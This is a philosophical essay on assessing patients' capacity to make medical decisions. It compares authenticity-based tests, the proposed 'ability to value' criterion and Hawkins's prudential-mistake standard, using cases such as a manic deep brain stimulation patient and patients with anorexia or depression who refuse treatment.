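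Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, developed a version of the fit test that allows a person's values to change. They hold that a person's true self consists of the values and rational beliefs that cohere with one another. A new value can become part of it if the person can make sense of the change through something they already valued. For example, Dickens's Scrooge stops being a miser after ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised. This matters to him because he already thought such a life was bad.

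### A man who chose mania

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and three colleagues, reports a real case in which these tests give different answers. A 62-year-old Dutch man had advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years earlier, he had begun deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes implanted in the brain deliver a current that eases the symptoms. The current had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabilizer did not help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his mood became normal and his insight and judgement returned, but he could not get out of bed. They found no setting that relieved his physical symptoms without making him manic.

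The patient could live in a nursing home, lucid but bedridden, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage everyday tasks. His doctors considered him competent when the stimulation was off, so they asked him then. He chose the ward, so they had him legally committed there.

Suppose that a month later, with the current on, he demands to leave the ward and start a business with borrowed money. An assessor could apply each test to both his actual choice and this imagined demand.

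| Test | Choosing the ward, with the current off | Demanding to leave, with the current on |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | His own, if he stands by his wish to move | His own, if he is delighted with his plan |
| History | Probably his own, since he wants to move because he has been unable to | Doubtful, since the current produced the wish |
| Fit | His own if he always valued an active life, less clearly so if he valued self-control more | Not his own, unless he was always reckless with money |

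The tests give broadly the same result for the choice he made, but different results for the manic demand. Someone who is manic may be entirely happy with what he wants, so both wishes pass the endorsement test, and the doctor cannot use it to decide which to follow. Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope made a similar objection on behalf of patients. As Pugh and colleagues report it, telling a person who is struggling to work out which of her desires are authentic that whatever she commits herself to will be authentic does not help her.

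The history test gives an uncertain result because the Dutch patient had agreed to the stimulation. Pugh and colleagues argue that someone who accepts brain stimulation to lose an anorexic desire can make sense of the change because she wanted it. The Dutch patient wanted to be able to move and accepted the mania as a side effect. Accepting a side effect is not the same as accepting the values that come with it, so the test probably counts against his demand, although he knew what he was agreeing to.

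Only the fit test clearly favours keeping him on the ward. But his doctors did not need that test, because mania had already made him incompetent. The arrangement resembles a Ulysses contract, in which a person agrees while well to treatment that they expect to refuse when ill. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* objects that supporters of such contracts presume that the person's long-held desires are the authentic ones, although it is hard to know which desires are authentic. That objection is weaker when the person can no longer understand or judge their situation.

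### What the stimulator may have changed

In *Authenticity or autonomy?* (2013), the philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested instead that the man may have chosen the current because he felt authentic when it was on and alienated when it was off. If so, he recognized the manic self as his own, and a doctor who treated it as foreign would have misunderstood him. Walter Glannon saw the problem as one of autonomy, since the man had used his decision-making capacity to choose a state in which he would lose that capacity.

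Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that Kraemer's suggestion is speculative because it relies on an interpretation of the case and not on the patient's own account. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to the verdicts in the table, which depend on facts about the man's earlier life and his reasons. An earlier reply to Kraemer, *Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014), disputes that authenticity and autonomy are separate principles that can conflict. On that view, authenticity is part of autonomy, so a competent choice may still not be autonomous.

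Leentjens returned to the case with two ethicists, Horstkötter and de Wert, in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017). They point out that a divorce or the death of a partner also changes how people see themselves, and nobody treats that as an ethical problem in itself. They would ask whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. The answer may depend on when the doctor asks, because mania can feel liberating while it lasts.

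Authenticity matters more when stimulation changes a person's values without affecting their understanding. Pugh and colleagues describe a man of 70 who developed strong sexual urges under stimulation. He did not want the urges and was dismayed that he could not control them. His values had not changed, so he could decide whether easier movement was worth the urges. Stimulation can also cause apathy, and an apathetic patient might want to continue the treatment because they no longer care about anything, including the apathy. Pugh and colleagues would give that preference much less weight, especially if the patient wanted something else when the stimulation was off.

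Richter is more reluctant to override the wishes of a person receiving stimulation. Suppose a patient's personality changes radically, so that they treat everyone badly and feel authentic doing so. Before the operation, they had asked doctors to remove the device if this happened. Richter thinks that advance instructions could help when a patient has an untreatable mania and can no longer decide, but that removing the device after a mere change of personality would be far too intrusive. Pugh and colleagues' approach gives the earlier values more authority, so the dispute is about whether those values should bind a person who can still decide.

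### Changing one's mind for good reasons

Any test that relies on earlier values risks penalizing people whose values have changed because they learned something. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who has been ill may make a choice they would never have expected of themselves, because they now know what the illness is like. A woman who always said she would fight cancer to the end might refuse a third course of chemotherapy after going through two. The illness led to her new preference, but only by giving her experience to learn from.

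A modest requirement of stability would not count against her. Hermann and colleagues cite Buchanan and Brock, who ask only that a person's values stay the same long enough to state a decision, begin to carry it out and stick to it. That excludes a patient who keeps switching between curative and palliative treatment, but not one who has changed her mind once. It also gives little help to critics of the four-abilities model, since a severely depressed patient may want the same thing every day for months and so meet the requirement.

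Her refusal would also pass under Pugh and colleagues' version, because she can explain it by her long-standing dislike of suffering without benefit. But a good explanation may be untrue. Hope and colleagues found that patients with anorexia may construct a preference to account for a fear, and believe it. This version also favours articulate patients, who can usually connect a new value to an old one, over people who have changed for equally good reasons but are bad at explaining them.

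### Patients who say the illness is part of them

Some patients regard the disorder as part of who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2003 paper by Tan, Hope and Stewart on young women who saw anorexia in this way. Ahlin quotes a later paper by the same group, in which patients said that "it would not be them if they recovered". Erler and Hope (2014) found that people with mental disorders take several positions on the matter:

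- The healthy self is the authentic one, and the disorder is foreign to it.
- Changes caused by medication are not authentic.
- The disorder is an authentic part of a single self.
- There are two selves, and both are equally authentic.
- Authenticity does not matter, only which life is better.

An assessor who applies the endorsement test has to accept a patient's statement that the anorexia is really her. To overrule her, the assessor must claim to know better than she does which values are hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that anyone who wants to use authenticity to find such patients incapable will probably have to deny them the final say on what is authentic. It also reports, from work by Hope and colleagues (2011, 2013), the practical difficulty that patients seem to describe the same experience in different words at different times. A patient who says "that's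 me" on Monday and "that's the anorexia" on Thursday may not have changed her mind.

Other patients separate themselves from the illness, at least in hindsight. Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, interviewed 29 young women aged 15 to 26 who had anorexia or had recently recovered from it. All of them thought compulsory treatment was right if needed to save a life, but they were much less willing to support it otherwise. Several argued that when people with anorexia accept a high risk of death, this is not usually their true or fixed view. Many had resisted treatment and were later grateful for it.

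This is useful evidence that a refusal may not last, but 26 of the 29 were in treatment at the time, and only two had turned treatment down. Women who identify with the illness and want to keep it were probably less likely to take part, and those in treatment may have learned from their therapists to describe anorexia as separate from themselves. Gratitude is also weak evidence about the patient's own values when she refused. It shows that she now prefers to have been treated, and that preference may have come with recovery.

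### Illness with no "before"

An eating disorder can begin before a person's adult values have settled, as Elwyn's did. A doctor cannot sensibly compare a 25-year-old woman's values with what she cared about in primary school. Chronic depression raises the same problem, as Rudnick conceded.

In these cases the fit test favours the illness, because the only values the patient has had as an adult formed around it. Pugh and colleagues accept this. They think a person with chronic anorexia may have built a coherent character around the wish to be thin, and that the wish can then be authentic. It follows that the longer an illness goes untreated, the stronger the patient's claim that their refusal of treatment is authentic. That may be right for someone who has tried everything, but it is uncomfortable when the patient never got decent treatment.

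Tan and colleagues' history test avoids this, because an assessor could ask what the patient would value if she had never been ill. But nobody knows what a woman who fell ill at eight would have cared about had she stayed well. The assessor would probably imagine an ordinary young woman and attribute that woman's values to the patient.

Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill proposed something similar for patients who shift between two sets of values. They suggest that if only one set falls within the range widely regarded as sensible, the doctor has some reason to think that it expresses the true self. Pugh and colleagues reply that it is odd to judge whether a value is someone's own by what everybody else values, and that doctors could use this rule to impose their idea of the patient's good while claiming to respect her autonomy. *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value: further reflections*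 (2017), a follow-up article in the same journal issue, advises families to let patients work out for themselves what shared values mean to them, since patients may feel alienated if others impose values on them. That is good advice for a family, but it does not help an assessor decide which set of values to follow.

### Whether an outsider can tell

Ahlin argues that no method could let an observer reliably determine whether another person's desire is authentic. Ahlin groups theories of authenticity by whether they rely on endorsement, origin or coherence, and considers what a doctor would have to find out to apply each kind.

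Ahlin examines endorsement theories, which hold that a desire is authentic if the person would approve of it after learning exactly why they have it. Nobody ever knows this, so a doctor cannot observe whether the person would approve. Even if someone did know, the doctor would have to confirm that they knew and that they truly endorsed the desire. Ahlin thinks this would take brain imaging and psychological knowledge that do not exist.

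To trace a desire's origin, the doctor would need to work out when it formed and whether the patient controlled how it formed. This might require deep psychological analysis, a full biography and interviews with people who knew the patient at the time, all with the patient's consent. A hospital could not do this for a patient who needs an operation this week.

To judge whether a patient's desires are coherent, the doctor would need a complete list of them, and could never know that the list was complete. Even with a complete list, the doctor could not tell from a mismatch which desire was the false one. Anna, for example, may never really have wanted to dance. When a woman tells her family that she is gay, her openness doesn't fit what they knew of her, but they would be wrong to call it inauthentic.

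The objection about coherence is the most damaging, because more information would not remove it. Someone has to make a moral judgement about which part of a life counts as the real one. The other objections are weaker. Ahlin sets a high standard of proof, but assessors do not have certainty about appreciation or reasoning either. Occasionally they can also observe a cause directly. The Dutch doctors saw the mania recede when they adjusted the current, so they could identify its cause without knowing the man's life history. They still could not have concluded that his manic wishes were not his own, since he might have agreed with Kraemer's interpretation.

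Pugh and colleagues offer a practical method, though not as a direct reply to Ahlin. The doctor encourages the patient to reflect over time, with and without stimulation, asks for the reasons behind a desire, and looks for conflicts with the patient's other beliefs and values. The method would probably help patients who are unsure what they want. Pugh and colleagues do not expect it to produce one answer for every kind of case, and they have not shown that two doctors using it would agree.

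Ahlin also limits the claim to content-neutral theories, so a theory that judged the content of desires might succeed where they fail. But a doctor who used such a theory would have to decide which desires a person can truly have, which would violate value neutrality.

In later work, Ahlin asked when a judgement of inauthenticity could be justified even if nobody can be certain of it. *What Justifies Judgments of Inauthenticity?* proposes content-neutral criteria that a desire can meet to varying degrees, and warns that applying them takes substantial moral deliberation. *A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy* restricts such judgements to people whose medical condition may lead them to hurt themselves or others. For these people, a desire is inauthentic to the extent that its causes are alien to the person and that it departs from their practical identity,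 roughly their established sense of who they are. On this account, a man of 40 who developed a sexual interest in children had an inauthentic desire, but a woman of 90 who takes up a new way of life does not have one.

These verdicts seem right, but they depend largely on the restriction. If the woman of 90 had early dementia and her new life involved giving away her savings, a doctor could question desires that nobody would question in a healthy woman who did the same. A diagnosis would determine whose values come under scrutiny, though the doctor would also have to find an alien cause and a departure from her identity to show incapacity.

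### A reason to look closer or a ground for overruling

A doctor's suspicion that a choice is inauthentic could be a reason to examine the patient more carefully or to take the decision away. In the 2017 paper, Ahlin supports only the more careful examination. Anna's doctor may have a duty to check again that Anna understands her situation, explain it in another way or ask a colleague to confirm what she has been told. Grisso and Appelbaum also treat an abrupt change in a patient's conduct as a reason for caution.

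Other writers, including Elliott and Tan's group, would count inauthenticity against capacity itself. In 2016 the psychiatrist Scott Kim proposed a middle position, in which inauthentic values count against capacity but are never enough by themselves to show that a person lacks it.

The cautious position has better support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that philosophical accounts of autonomy are so demanding that they seem to class far too many ordinary decisions as not autonomous. A capacity test that borrowed one of them would violate inclusivity. A closer look places little burden on the patient and will often reveal a problem that existing tests already cover. Anna may have misheard the risk of amputation, or may believe that her leg cannot heal whatever the surgeon does. Or she may be tired of ballet and relieved to have a way out, in which case her doctor should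 not interfere with her decision.

But a closer assessment does not resolve the cases that troubled the critics. If an apathetic patient has a stimulator, the doctor may be able to turn it off and ask again. The doctor cannot do the same for the young depressed patient who refuses antibiotics, because treating the depression takes weeks and the infection will kill within days. If a careful second interview shows that all four abilities are intact, a doctor who uses inauthenticity only as a warning sign has to accept the refusal and let the patient die.

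## The ability to value as a fifth criterion

The doctor could set aside whether the patient's wish to die is authentic and ask instead whether the patient can value anything and use those values to decide. Harcarik and colleagues propose making this ability a fifth requirement for capacity. Kim is one of the paper's three authors, so the proposal also revises the position on authenticity that Kim took in 2016.

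### Why a decision needs something that matters

Harcarik and colleagues say that we honour a patient's decision out of respect for autonomy, and they equate being autonomous with having capacity. They take their definition of an autonomous person from the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics, which describes someone who can deliberate about personal goals and act accordingly. The four standard abilities follow from this definition, because deliberating requires understanding, appreciation and reasoning, and acting on a medical decision means communicating a choice. But deliberation also requires goals, because someone to whom nothing mattered would have no reason to pick either of two options, even if they knew every fact about both.

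They add that making decisions based on one's values is an important part of human flourishing, and that people who can do this have a claim against interference.

A defender of the four-abilities model could reject the starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the four abilities came from the law, not from a theory of autonomy, so a competent decision may not be an autonomous one. But the claim that something has to matter to the person does not depend on that starting point and is very hard to deny. It is also more modest than Charland's claim that competence requires emotion, since the man who takes his tablets because of a promise is acting on a value whatever he feels.

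Harcarik and colleagues illustrate the ability with someone deciding whether to get a flu vaccine. This person knows what flu is like, how likely the side effects are, how long the visit will take and how vaccination protects other people. These facts alone don't determine the decision, because the person also thinks it important to protect their own health and that of their household and community, and would rather avoid the inconvenience of going to the clinic. They judge that other people's health matters more than a little convenience, so they decide to get the vaccine and go to the clinic.

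The first of the example's four components is that the person must have values, which are judgements that something matters whether or not one wants it. People can want something they consider unimportant or wish they did not want, but they cannot value something they consider unimportant. A value can therefore justify a choice as well as explain it. Values can change, but usually gradually.

The person must also be able to access those values when considering the reasons for each option. They then need practical reasoning to apply the values to this decision and work out which matters most. Finally, they must be motivated to act on their conclusion. On this account, someone who says they will get the vaccine but never takes a step towards it, despite facing no obstacle, has not completely decided, whereas someone who goes to the clinic and finds it shut has.

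Much of this can happen without conscious thought. Harcarik and colleagues require only that it should be possible to reconstruct the basis for the decision afterwards, including the values behind it.

### Four ways the ability can fail

The first failure is a lack of relevant values. For example, a depressed patient who refuses treatment only because refusing requires nothing further has no reason that an assessor could respect.

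Other depressed patients still have values but cannot access them because they feel too little. Strong emotion can have the same effect. Harcarik and colleagues describe someone who has a great fear of needles and can be treated only by injection. The patient had earlier said they wanted the treatment, but now fear overrides everything else. They understand why they should want the injection but do not feel that they want it.

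This patient may not have lost access to their values. If they can explain why they should want the injection, they apparently have access to the relevant value but fail to act on it. Harcarik and colleagues admit that small changes to a case can change the explanation of what has gone wrong. Similarly, Hermann and colleagues found three plausible interpretations of the patient who flees from a needle. This ambiguity does little harm if every interpretation leads to the same verdict, but it makes the four components less useful for telling patients apart.

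In their example of impaired practical reasoning, a man with schizophrenia agrees to have a pacemaker when a reassuring senior cardiologist talks to him. Over the next two days, he repeatedly refuses when a younger doctor tries to take him to the operating room. His choice depends on his mood and never lasts long enough to act on. But the four-abilities model already covers him, because someone who keeps reversing a decision fails to express a choice. He might also trust one doctor more than the other, which an assessor would need to rule out.

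The last example is a person with an addiction who weighs what matters to them, decides not to use a drug, and then gives in to the impulse.

The young depressed patient who refuses antibiotics for a blood infection can illustrate the four failures. Suppose the patient has all four standard abilities and gives one of these answers when the doctor asks about the refusal.

| What the patient might say | What it suggests |
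|---|---|
| "I don't care whether I live or die, or what you do." | No relevant values |
| "I know my sister used to matter to me, but I can't feel why she should." | Values out of reach |
| "In the morning I want to live for my sister. By evening I want it to be over. I can't say which counts for more." | Impaired practical reasoning |
| "I've decided to have the drugs, but I pull my arm away whenever the nurse comes." | Impaired action |
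| "I've thought about my sister and about getting better, and I still don't want another year like this." | Ability intact |

Whether the patient gives the first answer or the second makes little difference to the verdict on capacity, but it matters afterwards, because a relative who takes over the decision can follow values that the patient has but cannot access. The second and last answers lead to opposite verdicts, yet the same patient could give both in the same week.

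Harcarik and colleagues acknowledge that it may be very hard in practice to distinguish a missing value from one the patient cannot access, and that patients can be mistaken about their own motives. They therefore advise assessors to look into the ability to value when the other abilities seem intact but some dysfunction still appears to be influencing the decision, rather than treat it as a checklist item.

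### Two conditions for finding incapacity

An impaired ability to value shows incapacity only if the impairment is substantial and some dysfunction of the mind or brain explains it.

Requiring substantial impairment protects inclusivity, because ordinary people often find that their values conflict or do not cover a new situation, and they make choices that are mistaken by their own standards. Harcarik and colleagues note that most people with addictions who give in to an impulse still count as competent. Harcarik and colleagues do not say how severe an impairment must be, and leave this to the assessor's experience and judgement. Assessors already make such judgements about understanding and reasoning, but for those abilities they have decades of practice and a scored interview to help them.

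Requiring a dysfunction protects people with unusual values. Without this requirement, a clinician who disliked a patient's choice could too easily conclude that the patient was unable to value. The dysfunction need not be a diagnosed disorder, and a diagnosis does not establish incapacity, but an explanation that appeals to a dysfunction must meet the current standards of clinical science.

Harcarik and colleagues call this condition an "epistemic safeguard", meaning that it guards against error and is not part of what makes a person incapable. If two people were equally unable to value but a doctor could explain the inability in only one of them, only that person would lose the right to make the decision. This is defensible as caution, since the doctor has better evidence of that person's inability.

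The condition is hard to apply. *Assessing decision-making capacity in clinical practice in Norway*, a 2025 study, lists deciding whether an illness is driving a choice as a known difficulty of capacity assessment. Grief and shock create a further problem. Harcarik and colleagues say that people without any psychiatric diagnosis can have episodes of dysfunction serious enough to remove capacity. But a person who can think of nothing but a death in the family may have a mind that is working normally. The safeguard excludes very little if ordinary grief counts as dysfunction, but otherwise the criterion cannot help with some of the people Halpern was worried about.

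### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea that capacity requires values is older than this proposal. In 1989, a year after Grisso and Appelbaum set out their four abilities, Buchanan and Brock held that a competent person also needs a conception of the good, which is a minimally consistent and stable set of values that the person affirms as their own. Without one, a patient could not count an outcome as a benefit or a harm. *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity* describes their standard for a good decision as formal, meaning that the choice must be coherent and serve the person's ends.

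The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that the ability to value can outlast other abilities. She gave three marks of valuing: people think they are right to want what they want, their self-worth depends on achieving it, and it matters to them for more than the experience it would give them. She argued that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease still value things, because the disease reaches the brain areas needed for memory and language earlier than the areas most important for valuing.

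Jaworska concluded that these people's present values should guide those who decide for them, and should often count for more than instructions they wrote before they fell ill. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she did not conclude that they can make their own treatment decisions, since they fail on understanding and reasoning. Harcarik and colleagues consider the reverse case, a patient who understands and reasons well but cannot value.

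Karin Jongsma and colleagues dispute Jaworska's claim. They distinguish preferences, which rest on values developed over time, from wishes, which come and go, and think people with dementia probably have only wishes. *The problem of value change* (2024) replies that this depends on how one defines valuing, and that a person with a poor memory may still judge what is best for them. The definition of valuing also affects the new criterion. An assessor who thinks values must develop through years of reflection would find far more people unable to value than one who accepts a sincere judgement that something matters.

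In *Competence, Capacity, and Informed Consent*, Kluge (2005) objected that the standard tests define competence almost entirely in cognitive terms, although someone may be cognitively competent and still unable to give valid consent. Kluge added emotional and valuational requirements and applied the resulting theory to people in long-term care.

Kim's 2016 version was already called "the ability to value", but it tested authenticity. An assessor first asked whether the values behind a decision were the patient's own or out of character. If they seemed out of character, the assessor asked whether they had appeared with a mental disorder or an illness-related event, as when a depressed person stops taking medication and soon begins wanting to die. *The values and rules of capacity assessments* (Hass, 2022) quotes Kim's description of such a judgement as "an enemy within".

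Hawkins replied in the same 2016 volume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hawkins objected that Kim was so careful not to mistake a real change of mind for a symptom that many patients who seem to lack capacity would still pass. Hass gives the example of a person with severe lifelong depression who refuses treatment for an early cancer because death would end the depression. The refusal fits everything the patient has thought for years, so checking for inconsistency would not reveal a problem.

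Hass also argues that Kim's test could count a moment of clarity against someone. For example, a person who has refused help with drinking for years and suddenly accepts it is inconsistent. This objection is weaker, because Kim also required a pathological cause, and no disorder explains the wish to stop drinking.

The 2024 version drops authenticity, which avoids most of the problems with deciding which values are a person's own. A doctor assessing a woman who fell ill at eight can ask whether she has values now and whether she can use them, without needing to know what she would have cared about if she had stayed well.

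### How much reasoning already covers

Critics of the proposal can argue that part of it repeats the existing test of reasoning. *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity* describes the standard requirement as including some ability to see what the outcomes imply for one's own values and concerns. This is very close to Harcarik and colleagues' definition of practical reasoning.

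They answer that practical reasoning is distinct from reasoning with facts, even facts about oneself. The distinction is sound, but the existing test already goes beyond facts. They add closer attention to conflict between values. A patient could argue neatly from the wish to avoid suffering without ever weighing it against the wish to see a sister again. The patient would get full marks for that argument in the interview, but an assessor of practical reasoning would ask about the sister.

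Having values is more clearly a separate requirement. The standard definition of reasoning takes a patient's values as given, so it assumes that the patient has some. An indifferent patient can still give an argument that sounds complete by naming consequences they do not care about. An assessor using the existing interview might notice that the stated reasons are empty, but the scoring does not require assessors to check for this.

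Harcarik and colleagues think the four-abilities model can handle their cases only if assessors stretch appreciation until it effectively includes the ability to value. If they are right, some of the disagreement is over whether that ability should be a separate criterion or part of appreciation. A separate criterion would make explicit what the assessor is judging. A broader form of appreciation would fit more easily into existing law, but assessors would probably stretch it by different amounts.

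Harcarik and colleagues have not written new interview questions and have no data on how well assessors could use the criterion. They accept that they would have to reconsider if adding it made assessments worse, but they do not think the absence of data is a reason to keep the current criteria unchanged. Their argument justifies testing the criterion, but it is too weak to justify using it now to take decisions away from people, because someone wrongly found to lack capacity loses the right to make their own decision.

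### Whether failing to act is a failure of capacity

The fourth component is the most questionable. A person with an addiction who resolves not to use a drug, and then uses it, seems to have made a decision and broken it. Harcarik and colleagues reply that a decision which doesn't motivate action is incomplete. That strains the ordinary meaning of "decision", since people who give up smoking every January and start again in February do decide to stop.

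One alternative is to treat the problem as a lack of voluntariness. Valid consent must be voluntary, which writers on consent have mostly taken to mean that nobody else is using force, threats or improper inducements. Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman limited their 2009 account of voluntariness to outside pressures because that is how the law treats it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves open whether something inside a person can also make a choice involuntary. In the nineteenth century, the French psychologist Théodule Ribot wrote a book on diseases of the will. Charland later argued that an addiction can make a choice meaningless by almost guaranteeing what the person will choose.

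Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, list competence and voluntariness as separate conditions of valid consent. They are also wary of any view on which consent is valid only if it matches the person's values, because such a view would invalidate weak-willed and foolish decisions. This is in tension with the fourth component, although Millum is an author of both papers.

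Counting some failures to act as incapacity has a practical advantage. Harcarik and colleagues quote a patient with anorexia who badly wanted to eat the melon her mother had brought to the hospital, but her hands shook and she could not. If such a patient wants treatment but cannot bring herself to accept it, a finding of incapacity allows someone else to carry out her decision. Calling her refusal involuntary would describe it just as well, but would give a doctor weaker legal grounds to treat her where the law considers a choice involuntary only if other people pressured the patient.

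The advantage exists only when the patient has reached a conclusion of their own and cannot follow it. Addiction is a less convincing example, partly because the assessor usually has to judge a decision about treatment, not the decision to use the drug. Someone who gives in to a craving may still be able to decide about an operation a few days later.

### Valuing as a lower bar

Harcarik and colleagues add a requirement, so their proposal could only reduce the number of people who count as having capacity. Bromwich and Millum instead use the capacity to value to give some people more control over their lives. They argue that competence combines two rights, which writers have wrongly assumed require the same abilities. One is the power to give consent, which requires the capacity to value and a minimal understanding of what one is permitting. The other is the claim that others must not interfere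 for one's own good, which requires the capacity to be responsible for one's decisions.

Bromwich and Millum give the example of Medhi, a man with moderate dementia who has given blood for years and wants to do so again. The clinic also offers plasma donation, and he cannot remember the difference for long enough to compare the two. The four-abilities model implies that someone else would have to authorize his blood donation, which seems absurd. Bromwich and Millum think he can consent, because he is proud of helping others and knows what giving blood involves. Medhi also has leukaemia and wants to join an early trial of an experimental drug, which he wrongly believes will cure him. He has the power to consent to this too, but others may intervene because the risk is serious and he cannot take responsibility for it.

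Bromwich and Millum's argument also weakens part of the 2024 paper, which bases the claim against interference on the value of deciding for oneself. They reply that this value is only one part of a person's well-being, so a paternalist can count it, find that the harm of the decision is greater, and interfere anyway. They base the claim on responsibility instead, because people who can take responsibility for harming themselves can ask others to disregard that harm. Being responsible requires reasoning in light of one's values, so the ability to value is still necessary for full competence. The two papers are compatible on that point, although they give different reasons for it.

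In *Irrational People Have Rights Too*, Appel (2026) objects that the four-abilities model denies autonomy to people who have strong and longstanding preferences but cannot explain them to a doctor's satisfaction. Appel would rely on the patient's values where others know them, and otherwise on how consistent the patient's preferences are. This could conflict with the 2024 proposal. If a woman has refused surgery all her life and cannot say why, she would have a good case under Appel's approach for having her refusal respected, but an assessor following the 2024 proposal who could not reconstruct her values might suspect an impairment.

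*Wish to die trying to live* (2025) argues, on the contrary, that capacity should depend on the technical, cognitive elements. It discusses Sudiksha, a young woman in England who did not accept her doctors' view that she was dying and wanted to keep trying to live. Her hopes, beliefs and values were so closely connected that an outsider could only speculate about which of them explained her choice. This is a reason to be cautious about any test that requires an assessor to separate them.

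### Patients who value something unusual

The proposal's greatest strength is that it mostly avoids judging the content of people's values. Harcarik and colleagues discuss a person with body integrity identity disorder, who feels that a healthy limb is alien and wants a surgeon to remove it. The person compares a future of constant distress with one without the limb, gives more importance to relief, and decides on amputation. The person has a disorder and a very unusual wish, but their ability to value is intact, so the criterion gives no reason to find incapacity.

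Harcarik and colleagues add that amputation sometimes brings relief. That fact should be irrelevant if only the ability to value counts. Mentioning it may make readers more willing to accept the verdict, which would be harder to accept if amputation always made people more miserable.

An assessor of the ability to value would treat a refusal based on fear differently from someone who judges the content of the decision. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert described a patient with severe depression who refused electroconvulsive therapy out of deep fear, although it had helped before. In their view, doctors should overrule the refusal because most reasonable people would think it irrational. An assessor of the ability to value would instead ask whether the patient thinks avoiding the procedure matters more than recovery, or whether fear is stopping the patient from taking recovery into account.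 The assessor would rely on the patient's own judgement to answer this, if they can find out what it is.

Hass argues that no test of capacity is neutral, because a rule that ignores patients' values itself rests on a value judgement and can have serious consequences for them. This is true, but it does not show that all tests are equally intrusive. A society can have moral reasons for telling doctors not to judge patients' religions, and the doctors can still follow the instruction. The assessor's opinions are more likely to affect a judgement that a patient has lost access to "relevant" values, because the assessor must decide which considerations ought to have come up.

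Harcarik and colleagues look for impaired reasoning in patients with anorexia who cannot settle a conflict between thinness and survival, and for impaired action in those who want to eat but cannot. They recommend a long conversation with each patient and reject any general verdict on these patients' capacity.

But a patient who consistently ranks thinness above life, after considering what she would lose, seems to have the full ability to value. She has values, can access them, weighs them and acts on the result. The proposal would therefore allow her to refuse treatment, although patients like her did much to persuade critics that the standard tests were incomplete. The depressed patient who gives the last answer in the table would also keep the right to refuse antibiotics, even if the depression was likely to lift within months.

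Hawkins's complaint about Kim's caution therefore also applies to the new version. Harcarik and colleagues could reply that some of these patients really are able to decide, and that respecting values has to include values that lead to an early death. They see no need for Hawkins's solution, which would let an assessor consider how badly a choice is likely to turn out for the patient. Without something like it, a patient can use every part of the ability to value and still give up a life they would soon have been glad to have.

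## Judging whether a choice defeats the person's own interests

Hawkins would find some patients incapable even though they have all four standard abilities and the ability to value. *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity* defines capacity as the ability to track one's own interests at least as well as most people can.

### From good reasoning to good results

The argument starts from Buchanan and Brock's remark that competence is always competence at something, in this case making good enough decisions. Hawkins answers their formal standard by arguing that a decision's form matters only because badly formed decisions tend to miss their aim, which in medicine is usually the patient's own welfare.

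The standard compares a person with "most people" in order to be inclusive. Assessors should look only for people who are more likely than others to make serious mistakes about their own good. The healthy man who dreads life in a wheelchair meets the standard because his forecast of that life is no less accurate than most people's.

A defender of the four-abilities model could object that a medical decision aims at whatever the patient wants, which may be to obey God or to save their family money. Hawkins answers that welfare is only the default aim. People who can look after their own interests are free to sacrifice them, but that freedom means little to someone who cannot look after them. This answer is convincing for a patient who cannot take in what they are giving up, but less so for one who understands the loss and still puts another aim first.

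### Two requirements that must both hold

Hawkins keeps the four abilities as necessary. A patient who has all four lacks the capacity to make a particular decision only if two further things are true:

1. There is good evidence that the patient is making a serious prudential mistake now.
2. The patient has a condition, and there is evidence that people with this condition make such mistakes more often than usual.

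A serious prudential mistake is an irrevocable choice of something much worse for the person than an easily available alternative. Smaller mistakes do not count, because assessors would need a detailed and controversial theory of welfare to identify them. Hawkins thinks the broad elements of happiness, engagement and suffering are enough to identify large mistakes, since almost every theory gives them some weight. Happiness means a generally positive emotional outlook on life, not passing pleasure. Engagement means taking part in the relationships and projects that matter deeply to the person. Suffering, whether physical or psychological, makes a person's life worse.

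The assessor estimates how much of each element this person would probably experience under each option. The person's present values are good evidence of this, but not conclusive. Suppose a man takes a job abroad for the salary and finds that he misses his children more than he enjoys the money. His choice fitted his values when he made it, but he now regards it as a mistake. Hawkins therefore asks how the person would probably see the decision over time, while living with the results.

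This has an awkward consequence when a patient refuses life-saving treatment. Only a patient who survives can look back on the choice, so the only later point of view is the one the patient would have if treated. For Hawkins, choosing death is a serious mistake if the patient's remaining life would have contained significantly more good than bad. On this view, the patient's present wish to die matters only as evidence of how the patient would feel later.

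Hawkins would have a psychiatrist with special training and knowledge of the patient group lead the assessment, rather than leave these judgements to relatives or general clinicians. Several people would have to justify their view to one another in terms of the three elements. If they could not agree that the patient was making a serious mistake, the patient would decide. The training materials and most of the evidence do not exist yet, and Hawkins does not want anyone to use the test until they do.

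### Terence, Donna and a man who has been ill for twenty years

Hawkins invented a patient, Terence, based loosely on the people in Tan's study. Terence's doctors diagnosed anorexia two years ago. He was stable for a while but has begun to lose weight again, and he will probably die unless he accepts medical feeding. He agrees that he is ill and dangerously thin and that he may die, but says he would rather die than gain weight. Under the standard test he has capacity, and he dies in his apartment some weeks later. Under Hawkins's test he lacks the capacity to refuse, because he has a good chance of full recovery this early in the illness and so is probably giving up many years that he would have valued.

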